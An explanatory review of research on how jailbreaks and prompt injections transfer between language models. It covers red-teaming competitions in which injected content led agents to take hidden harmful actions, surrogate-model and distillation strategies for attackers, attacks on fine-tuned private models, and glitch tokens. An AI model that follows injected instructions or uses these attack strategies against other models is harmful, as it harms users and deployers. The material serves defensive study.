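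If the same is true within a model family, testing a weak model is a poor way to find attacks that work on a stronger one. But the competitions included few suitable pairs of models from the same family, and participants had no reason to make an attack stronger than its target required.

### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and two government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

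The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one passage of the material the agent would read and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. Usually the agent also had to conceal the action from its user for the attack to succeed. In one scenario, participants had to write an email that made the agent mark a message about an urgent deadline as read. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether its final answer showed any sign of it.

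Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13. They saw random aliases instead of the models' names, so a model's reputation could not attract or deter them. The number of people who attacked a model also had no clear relation to how often attacks on it succeeded.

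Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed, advantages real attackers seldom have. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off their separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

### Replaying the winning attacks

The organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They tried each attack once on each of the 13 original models and two additional ones, but did not try the computer-use attacks on models that can't read images.

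The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. The attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models but never on Opus 4.5. The organisers published 95 successful attacks on the Qwen model because none of them had worked on a closed model.

The table shows results for models from the same developer and, for comparison, some unrelated ones. The ranges 44–81% and 12–69% cover all targets, and each pair's own rate lies somewhere within its range.

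| Attacks that had broken | Tried on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12–69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% or less |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | above 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 | above 10% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
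| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |

The Claude models are the only clear example of one generation in several sizes. The attack success rate fell as size increased, from 1.3% for Haiku, the smallest, to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus, the largest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Haiku ran with written reasoning on and the other two ran with it off.

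Attacks from Sonnet were unusually effective against Opus. Opus failed on 2.5% of all replayed attacks, or about 67. These included at least 22 of the 44 attacks from Opus itself and at least 18 (12%) of the 150 from Sonnet. That leaves at most 27 successes among the 2,485 attacks from all other models, or about 1%. The success rate for Sonnet's attacks can't have been much above 30%, because they account for at most about 45 of the 67 failures.

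This may be because Sonnet is closely related to Opus, or because Sonnet is itself robust. But attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4, which were also among the more robust models, worked on Opus only 1% to 5% of the time. This suggests that lineage had some effect, though Sonnet is too robust to represent the weak surrogate models that developers worry about.

The other pairs say more about successive versions than about sizes:

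- GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were both robust, and attacks passed between them in both directions more than 10% of the time.
- Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more robust than the older Nova 1 Premier, although Lite is the cheaper product line. When Lite did take the harmful action, however, it was more likely to satisfy the judge of its final answer.
- Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the replayed attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45%. The older model's figure includes 344 attacks that had already broken it, but even if all of those had worked again, it would have failed on about 37% of the rest.
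- Moonshot's Kimi K2 failed on 30% with written reasoning and 35% without it.

### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in its data. The 44 scenarios included leaking medical records and overcharging for insulin. Gray Swan reports success rates from 1.47% to 6.49%.

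For the replay, the organisers selected 4,700 attacks, up to five per model and scenario, and ran them on 19 models. As before, attacks that had broken robust models transferred best. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says 15% to 50% of attacks worked on other models.

The organisers also found that attacks often transferred between models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. They conclude that such models share weaknesses. This is plausible, but unrelated models may also share many failures if they are equally easy to attack. The two Sonnets are successive versions, while GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o but was not proportionally more robust.

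Other OpenAI models differed more. Attacks that broke o3 transferred especially well, while the smaller o3-mini was among the easiest targets for attacks developed on other models. The later o4-mini was about as capable as o3-mini, but its robustness was very different.

A single attack template worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on its Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on its larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It worked in 33% on two models from other developers, Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. The Google models may have shared a weakness, though a single template is weak evidence. In the 2026 competition, nearly identical attacks from one template worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios, so some weaknesses extend well beyond one developer's models.

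### What the direction means for an attacker

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that "cheap tricks that work on weak models don't scale". *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, one of the government institutes involved, likewise says attacks transfer from more robust to less robust models "but not the other way around". On this view, a developer should worry most about attacks on its strongest model, since they probably threaten the whole family.

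Some asymmetry is unavoidable when one model fails more often than another, as in the earlier example of 100% transfer in one direction and 10% in the other. This asymmetry doesn't show that the models have different kinds of weakness. If participants had tried the same attacks on Haiku and Opus, and every attack that broke Opus had also broken Haiku, then 0.5/1.3, or 38%, of the attacks that broke Haiku would also have broken Opus. In the replay, 10% or less did, so either the two models' weaknesses overlapped less than they could have, or participants used weaker attacks on Haiku.

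The choice of scenarios also contributed, because successful attacks on Opus could only come from scenarios in which someone had broken it, and these were probably easier for attackers in general. This makes the 44% to 81% range hard to interpret. The problem matters less for attacks passing from weaker models to Opus. Even if only about a third of the attacks on weaker models came from scenarios in which Opus could fail, a 1% success rate overall would mean only about 3% in those scenarios.

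Even a low transfer rate can be useful to an attacker. The table gives a rough estimate of the attempts needed for one success on Opus 4.5 if the attacker forwards only attacks that already worked on a practice model. The Gemini estimate assumes that attacks transfer at the 1% average.

| Practice model | Attempts on practice model | Attempts on Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 330–830 | about 3–8 |
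| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 770 or more | 10 or more |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 1,200 | about 100 |

An attacker who practises on a sibling model makes more attempts in total, but far fewer of them on Opus. This helps the attacker mainly if Anthropic monitors Opus more closely than Haiku and Sonnet. The most vulnerable model is the worst one to practise on here, because so few of the attacks that work on it also work on Opus.

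### Attackers who don't stop at the first success

Participants wrote the replayed attacks to break a particular model. The 2025 prizes rewarded the number and speed of successes, so a participant with a working attack did best to move on to the next scenario. Attacks developed on an easy target are therefore only just strong enough to break it. The experiments did not include anyone who kept improving an attack on the weak model in order to use it on the strong one.

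Once two attacks both work every time on the weak model, such an attacker can't find out which is stronger by repeating them on that model. The attacker needs a harder test, such as requiring one attack to work in many scenarios, as the universal injections made on Qwen3-4B had to.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) suggests that the competition's participants missed many effective attacks. GPT-Red is a model trained to attack other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. It broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the 2026 competition, while human participants had broken it in 13%. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 directly, so the result doesn't measure transfer from a smaller model. But it means that the failure of one set of human-written attacks on a robust model is weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

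Two other studies come closer to testing whether attacks transfer from a weak model to a stronger one in the same family. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained a model to jailbreak others over several turns of conversation. After training against the 7B model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the attacker succeeded 87.8% of the time on that model and 64.2% on the 72B model. It succeeded only 43.2% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 45.3% on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, although both are much smaller than the 72B Qwen.

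Here an attacker that had learned on a small model kept almost three quarters of its success on a model from the same family about ten times as large. It carried over a way of conducting the conversation, which it could adapt to the target's replies, whereas the competitions replayed fixed text. But as in the experiment by Hofer and colleagues, the models from other families may simply have been harder to attack.

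*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed conversation templates among open models and found that transfer did not rise or fall steadily with size. It recommends larger open models as stand-ins for closed ones because attacks found on them transfer more widely. Similarly, Yin and colleagues found that practice on a very weak model helped little against GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Whether the smallest model is the least robust

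These findings matter to a developer with a small public model mainly if that model is the weak one. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of size in two model families. One was Pythia, an older research family whose models share an architecture and a training corpus across sizes. The researchers turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers, without safety training, and attacked them with GCG.

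When Pythia models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Results for Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed.

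Among the safety-trained chat versions of Qwen2.5, by contrast, each larger model from 0.5B to 14B refused more reliably under attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, because larger models in their experiments needed fewer examples, but more computing power, to learn to resist an attack. Size may therefore help mainly by making safety training more effective, in which case a small model with thorough safety training could be more robust than a large one with little.

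*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attack on Qwen2.5 requires. GCG, a token-search attack, needed about twenty times as much for the 7B model as for the 0.5B model. Each step takes about fifteen times as much computation on the 7B, so most of the increase probably comes from running a larger model. Size gave much less protection against jailbreaks that rely on wording. The success an attacker could achieve with a given amount of computation fell by a factor of 2.6 for these jailbreaks, compared with 19.7 for GCG.

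Newer tests give conflicting results about which size is most vulnerable, even within the same family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three models, the flagship Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a test in which Luna was the most vulnerable, followed by Terra and then Sol. OpenAI's own prompt-injection tests gave the reverse order, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

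Studies of other models also conflict. *INFUSE* (2026) tested prompt injections on 19 models, and *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tried 94 harmful questions on small open models. *RIPA* (2026) injected instructions into the data that language models read while controlling a robot.

| Source and test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier, success within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Luna, 43.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0% |
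| TechRepublic, average success | GPT-5.6 Luna, 2.94% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% |
| *INFUSE* | GPT-5-Nano, 8.4% | GPT-5, 26.3% |
| *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* | Qwen3 1.7B, 71% | Qwen3 4B, 0% |
| *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* | Gemma 3 1B, 63% | Gemma 3 4B, 0% |
| *RIPA*, explicit override | Llama 3 8B, 0% | Llama 3.3 70B, 100% |

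Some of the low figures may not indicate real resistance. GPT-5-Nano may have been unable to carry out some injected tasks, as Hofer and colleagues suspected of Gemma3-4B. *INFUSE* reports a success rate of 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a spending limit cut those runs short. In the test with 94 questions, Mistral's 7B model had no failures, partly because it often returned an empty answer. The attacks in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* often succeeded against a 7B Mistral model, so the zero rates for the 4B models might also rise under stronger attacks.

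The robot experiment shows how much the ranking can depend on a single kind of attack. The 8B Llama resisted injections that openly told it to override its instructions, but it failed every time on two other kinds that imitated the structure of its input. The 70B model failed on all three. The 70B model was also a later version of Llama, so size was not the only difference.

In the test that Schneier quotes, injections against Anthropic's newer models succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Opus 5, 2.6% on Mythos 5 and 5.9% on Sonnet 5. A model's age can matter more than its size. GPT-Red's attacks of one type succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained to resist them. An attacker looking for a developer's weakest model might therefore do better to start with the oldest one still available.

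## Why attacks transfer: 380 pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models

The competitions showed which attacks transfer between models but couldn't explain why. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) concluded that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it is strong against the model it first broke and if the two models represent text in similar ways. The final version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

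If this is right, shared lineage matters because it makes models internally similar. An attacker without a model from the target's lineage might then get the same advantage by making an unrelated model more similar to the target.

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight chat models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters: seven Llama models, seven Gemma models and six Qwen2.5 models. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten answers per input from each model. Another language model scored the roughly two million answers from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

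### Strength, success and transfer

A jailbreak's strength against a model is the average score of the ten answers, and its success is the highest score. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.8, the strength is 0.08 and the success is 0.8. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a single answer can easily be misleading. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that even ten answers were far too few, because some harmful answers are too rare to appear in ten tries.

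The transfer score measures how well a jailbreak's strength against one model, the source, predicts whether it breaks another, the target. A jailbreak counts as breaking the target if its success there is at least 0.5. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that broke the target was stronger against the source than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

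The score can be high even when few attacks carry over. In the earlier example, a weak model fails on 200 of 1,000 attacks and a strong model fails on 20 of the same 200. If strength is treated as yes or no, the score from the weak model to the strong one is (800 + 180/2)/980, or about 0.91, although only 10% of the attacks carry over. In the other direction, every attack carries over but the score is only 0.55, because the strong model's results are little help in predicting which other attacks will break the weak one.

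Angell and colleagues averaged the scores for the two directions, which would give 0.73 here. The averages therefore measure how closely two models' weaknesses are related, but not how often an attacker with the weak model would succeed against the strong one. The 380 pairs count each combination of models once in each direction, so averaging leaves only 190 different comparisons.

### Measuring how similar two models are

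A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, its internal representation of the text. These numbers can't be compared directly between models, because a larger model usually has longer lists and any two models may arrange them differently. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model places close together:

1. Run 10,000 harmless prompts through the first model and record the numbers at each prompt's last token, about four fifths of the way through the model's layers.
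2. For each prompt, find the 100 other prompts with the closest numbers, and draw a link to each of them.
3. Do the same with the second model.
4. Divide the number of links that both models have by the number that at least one of them has.

Here is an example with four prompts and one link per prompt.

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| How to bake bread | How to bake a cake | How to bake a cake |
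| How to bake a cake | How to bake bread | How to bake bread |
| How to repair a bicycle | A poem about a bicycle | How to bake bread |
| A poem about a bicycle | How to repair a bicycle | How to repair a bicycle |

Model A places the repair question near other text about bicycles, and model B places it near another set of instructions. The models share three of the five different links that appear in total, so their similarity is 3/5 = 0.6.

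With 100 neighbours per prompt, a similarity of 0.28 means that the two models' lists of neighbours have about 44 in common on average. Two random lists would have about one in common, for a similarity of 0.005.

The prompts are harmless, so the measure doesn't directly compare how models refuse. A listener at Angell's talk objected that a model before and after refusal training would look almost the same on this measure but respond very differently to harmful requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples are possible, but argued that it is more impressive to predict jailbreak transfer from similarity on harmless prompts than from similarity on harmful ones. The researchers chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the link look somewhat stronger than it would with a layer fixed in advance.

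### What the comparisons found

No pair of highly similar models had a low transfer score. Some dissimilar pairs also had high scores, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Angell calls the overall correlation between similarity and transfer loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, which form 15 different pairs. Three of those pairs consist of two versions of the 70B Llama.

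Attacks may transfer well between dissimilar models because some attacks are strong against almost every model. An attack's strength on one model would then predict its success on another even if the two had nothing special in common, much as hard inputs made independently written programs fail together. Ball and colleagues found evidence of this in individual requests. Requests that activated a model's refusal direction less were easier to jailbreak, and attacks on them transferred more. Similarity of meaning between requests predicted transfer only weakly.

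According to the final version of the study, jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that a model may fail to decode a disguised request and give a useless answer, which the judge scores as a failed attack.

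Angell and colleagues counted all generations of Llama as one family and all generations of Gemma as another. This puts 57 of the 190 comparisons within a family and 133 between families. Only 23 compare different sizes of the same generation, and 15 of those are within Qwen2.5. In the talk, Angell showed within-family and between-family pairs separately and said that the between-family pairs were less similar. But Angell did not give separate transfer rates, so the results don't show how much more often attacks transfer within a family than between families.

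### Training a model on another's harmless answers

Similarity and transfer could be correlated for some other reason, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made three pairs of unrelated models more similar and checked whether attacks transferred better. In each pair, the larger model was the teacher and the target of the attacks, and the smaller model was the student and the surrogate.

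The teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions, and the student trained on the answers. The researchers never sent the teacher a harmful request, since a real attacker might want to avoid attention. They also added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to the training data. Without these, Angell said, the training would have destroyed the student's safeguards.

Similarity between Gemma 2 27B and its student, Qwen2.5 14B, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 out of 100 neighbours to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs, in which Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the increase came early in training.

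Jailbreaks that were strong against the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. Some of this improvement may come from a change in which attacks counted as strong. Angell described a role-playing jailbreak that worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen mostly resisted it too. The jailbreak would then no longer count as strong, and the average success of the remaining strong attacks on Llama would rise, even though none of them had become more effective. The trained student would still help an attacker, but only by filtering out attacks that would fail on Llama.

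A second test partly avoided this problem by using new attacks. The researchers made GCG strings on each student before and after its training, and the strings made afterwards always transferred better. The gain was small for the smallest pair, about half for the next and larger still for the biggest. Angell thinks the size of the student matters most, but the teachers also differed in size, and three pairs are too few to settle this.

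In 2025 Angell and colleagues wrote that the increase in similarity "causally" improved transfer. In the final abstract they wrote that the training "systematically" increases transfer. This is the safer claim, because training on a teacher's answers changes a student in many ways besides increasing the similarity they measured. A useful control would be to train the same student on a third model's answers and see whether attacks on the original target improve just as much.

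The role-playing example also suggests that students can pick up a teacher's defences, but Meade and colleagues found that imitating Llama 2's answers did not pass on its resistance to GCG. Both results can hold if imitation passes on resistance to some familiar jailbreaks but not to attacks optimised against the student. Angell warned against drawing large conclusions from one jailbreak. When asked whether Qwen had learned its resistance from Llama or gained it from extra training, Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell.

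When Angell and colleagues trained a 3B Llama on the answers of an 8B Llama, the similarity between the two models hardly changed. They explain that small models are often already distilled from larger ones or trained on the same data, and they suspect that a small model's capacity also limits how closely it can match a large one. Either way, an attacker who downloads a small model from the same family starts with much of the similarity they would have to create if they used an unrelated model. But the researchers did not report the effect on attacks, so the experiment does not show how dangerous the small model is.

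### Weaknesses that survive fine-tuning

Two models are even more closely related when one starts from the other's parameters. Many companies download an open model, fine-tune it and keep the result private. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with the original model can attack these private versions without querying them.

The researchers took eight open chat models that already had safety training and fine-tuned each on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. They then developed GCG attacks on the original models and tried them on the fine-tuned versions. They also tried their own attack, which uses the original model's internal activity to favour prompts likely to still work after fine-tuning. The table gives average success rates on the fine-tuned versions for 100 harmful requests.

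| Original model | GCG, made on the fine-tuned version | GCG, made on the original | New attack, made on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |

An attacker using GCG with only the original model could succeed a third to a half as often as one with the private model's parameters. The new attack, using only the original model, succeeded more often than GCG did with full access to the private model. Further training with human feedback lowered the new attack's success rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points.

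As a share of all requests, GCG attacks transferred about ten times as often from Llama 2 7B to its fine-tuned versions as they did between the 7B and 13B models in the LARGO study. The studies used different requests and judges, and fine-tuning often weakens refusals, so the effect of shared parameters may be smaller than this. But attacks developed on the model a target was fine-tuned from also worked better than attacks developed on unrelated models. Weakened refusals can't explain that difference, because they would make the target easier to attack from any source.

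Tan and colleagues argue that the original model already contains the information needed to predict transfer. For Llama 2 7B, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity predicted whether an attack would carry over with an accuracy of around 75% or more. But only 24.4% of GCG attacks carried over in the main test, and at that rate always predicting failure would be right about 76% of the time. The better evidence is that using the model's internal activity to guide a token search similar to GCG raised average success on the versions of Llama 2 7B from 24.4% to 56.6%.

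The new attack often worked even when it was made on an original model unrelated to the fine-tuned target, with success rates above 60% for many such pairs. The original that a target was fine-tuned from was usually the best source for attacks on it, but attacks made on Qwen 7B worked better on a fine-tuned DeepSeek model than on the fine-tuned version of Qwen. The fine-tuned DeepSeek models were the easiest to break overall, so the target's vulnerability can matter more than shared lineage.

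### Lineage or general convergence

These results have two possible explanations. Models may be similar mainly because they share an origin, in which case a developer could protect its strongest model by building it separately from its small open ones. Or all capable models may become similar as they improve, with lineage adding little. Angell and colleagues favour the second explanation, which is known as the Platonic representation hypothesis. Its supporters argue that models trained on different data and for different purposes converge on the same statistical picture of the world.

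The similarity of unrelated models supports them. Before any distillation, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 14B shared about 44 out of 100 neighbours, compared with one expected by chance. Attacks from the wrong original model often succeeded in Tan and colleagues' experiment, which also supports them, as do the shared errors of accurate models on leaderboards.

But lineage mattered in both studies. Pairs from the same family were more similar, and the matching original was usually the best source of attacks. Convergence probably explains why attacks transfer between unrelated models at all, while a common origin makes transfer more likely. To measure what lineage adds beyond similarity, researchers could compare sibling pairs with equally similar pairs of unrelated models. If attacks transferred equally well in both groups, an attacker would have no reason to prefer a sibling to an equally similar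 unrelated model.

Transfer may not require similar representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently. Any input that breaks one must break the other, but an attack that directly changes one network's internal numbers need not work on the other. The study also includes attacks of this kind on language models, which broke the model they were made for but failed to transfer. Ordinary jailbreaks are text, which every model accepts, so they can transfer between models that behave alike but work differently inside. This is another possible explanation for the dissimilar pairs with high transfer scores.

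### The case for safeguards outside the model

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers. Safety training changes a model's parameters, and an attacker can train a surrogate to resemble the resulting model using only harmless answers. They argue that strengthening the safety training can't fix this. A separate classifier can check a finished answer, and the developer can audit or replace it without retraining the model. With a classifier, the model also doesn't have to balance helpfulness against caution in every answer.

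The experiments support the diagnosis better than the remedy of external classifiers, which Angell and colleagues did not test. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, a filter that looked for unnatural text stopped none of the attacks, because they read naturally enough to pass. A classifier that looks for harmful content might do better, but it is a trained model too and has its own weaknesses. If a developer puts the same classifier in front of every model size in a family, an attack that gets past it can reach all of them. A developer who publishes the classifier, as Meta did with Llama-Guard, gives attackers a copy to practise on. An external check also does not protect an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

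It seems that changing the model itself can also help. Tan and colleagues secretly rearranged and rescaled an open model's parameters, without changing its answers, before fine-tuning it. In tests on four original models, this cut their attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%, with no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It is unclear why this works, because the changes they describe also leave the activity passed from layer to layer the same until fine-tuning begins. The method protects only models that the developer keeps private.

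Angell is also working on a better training method, which teaches a model to respond to a request the same way with or without a jailbreak attached. The model answers the request with the jailbreak, then the same model grades that answer without seeing the jailbreak. Developers could add new jailbreaks to the training as people discover them.

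## gpt-oss and GPT-5: a vocabulary shared by open and closed models

Models with the same vocabulary split text into exactly the same tokens. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use an extended version of the vocabulary of its closed models, so anyone who downloads gpt-oss can see how training changed each token in it. In September 2025, the researcher Lennart Finke used the gpt-oss weights to find tokens that GPT-5 mishandles and phrases that were probably in GPT-5's training data. However, the vocabulary is only part of the cause of these failures, and models that share one often fail on different tokens.

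### How a vocabulary is built

Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, usually by byte-pair encoding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. Software splits a sample of text into words, and the words into bytes, the units computers use to store characters. It then merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new vocabulary entry, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the developer's chosen size.

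Suppose the sample contains "that" ten times, "hat" five times and "at" four times. The pair a-t occurs 19 times, more than any other, so "at" becomes an entry. The next merge adds "hat", because h precedes "at" 15 times, and the one after that adds "that". The tokenizer later applies the same merges in the same order to all text. The word "that" always becomes a single token, so the entry "hat" appears only in other words. If the model's training text contains no such words, that entry never appears in training.

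Each vocabulary entry has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The numbers start random, and training gives them meaning mainly when the entry appears in the training text. An entry that rarely appears there can become a glitch token, which the model handles erratically.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that models with many under-trained entries tended to have a large vocabulary or one built from text unlike their training data. GPT-NeoX 20B, trained on the dataset used to build its vocabulary, had 10 confirmed under-trained entries, while OLMo v1.7 7B, which uses the same vocabulary but different training data, had 178. Some under-trained entries are left over from merging, like "hat" in the example, and others come from very few documents. Several long entries in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a programming model, came from a single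 document about long variable names. Variable names and their parts make up 44% of the under-trained entries in StarCoder2's vocabulary, according to *From Where Words Come* (2026), which recommends giving large code repositories less influence when the vocabulary is built.

Spam has a similar effect because it repeats the same phrases often. Zhang and colleagues had experts label the more than 1,600 entries in GPT-4o's vocabulary that contain over two Chinese characters. The experts classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 from online gambling and 219 from adult content. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted entries.

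### Finding under-trained entries in the weights

Land and Bartolo detect these entries from a model's parameters. Many models have two tables of embeddings, one for reading tokens and one for producing them. In the reading table, training leaves the numbers of an unused entry near their small starting values or shrinks them towards zero. A short embedding therefore suggests an unused entry, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.

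The table for producing tokens gives a different sign. At every step, training makes the model less likely to produce tokens that are not the correct next one. Entries that are never correct all get pushed in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of entries known to be unused, call the result u, and measure how far the direction of each embedding w is from it:

distance = 1 − (w · u) / (|w| |u|)

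A small distance suggests an under-trained entry. The method then prompts the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of entries and confirms an entry as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1%. On OLMo, whose training data is public, these measures closely tracked how often each entry had occurred in training. Testing the suspicious 2% found 175 under-trained entries, and testing the whole vocabulary found only 16 more.

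The method needs a model's parameters, but its results can also apply to closed models. Several open models from other developers use extended versions of GPT-4's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo found that all OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the under-trained entries from those open models. Someone looking for glitch tokens in a closed model can therefore use an open model with the same vocabulary, even if it comes from a different developer.

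### What the gpt-oss weights suggested about GPT-5

According to OpenAI, the gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 entries and extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini with markers for its chat format. GPT-5 also uses the GPT-4o vocabulary. Finke measured the length of each embedding in gpt-oss and found about 936 very short ones, mostly for reserved markers and bytes that never occur in valid text.

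Among the entries with characters outside the basic English set, many of those with the longest embeddings were Chinese spam phrases or words in languages such as Abkhaz and Armenian. Finke had expected rare entries to have short embeddings and did not find out why these were long. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India.

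Finke then took about 50 Chinese entries with the longest embeddings and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language, giving each model four tries per entry. As a control, Finke gave the same task to Claude 4, which always answered correctly. OpenAI's vocabulary or training is therefore a likely cause of the errors, since the phrases are not unusually hard for language models in general.

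The published table has 49 rows. If an entry counts as missed when a model got it right at most once in four tries, the results are:

| Model | Entries missed | Of these, also missed by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21 | |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 21 (54%) |
| GPT-5 nano | 31 | 19 (61%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 16 (67%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 19 (58%) |

All five models missed the same 14 entries and recognised the same 8, so they agreed on 22 of the 49. If they had failed independently at the rates in the table, they would have agreed on about four. Their failures are clearly related, but when either gpt-oss model missed an entry, GPT-5 also missed it only about 60% of the time. GPT-5 missed 43% of all entries, so choosing entries that a gpt-oss model missed is only a modest improvement over choosing at random when looking for GPT-5's misses.

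Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. An entry that a model translates correctly half the time would still count as missed in 5 out of 16 sets of four tries. Larger models also did not always do better. GPT-5 mini missed every entry that GPT-5 missed and 18 more, but nano, which is smaller than mini, did better than mini, and the smaller gpt-oss model did better than the larger one.

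Finke was mainly interested in the entries that GPT-5 recognised. A model is unlikely to translate an entry correctly unless the entry was in its training data. On this basis, Finke concluded that OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 and gpt-oss models on phrases from adult websites. Models were more often right about phrases with more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code (rank correlation 0.448). Some of these results were spam and others were lists of terms to block. The correlation doesn't prove that GitHub was the source, since those phrases may be more common everywhere.

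### How much the open weights added

OpenAI publishes its vocabularies, so anyone with enough time could test every entry on GPT-5 without gpt-oss. Zhang and colleagues found most of their polluted entries by reading the list, and tested closed models without access to the weights. Finke did not compare entries with long embeddings against randomly chosen Chinese entries, so the experiment does not show how much gpt-oss's weights improved the search.

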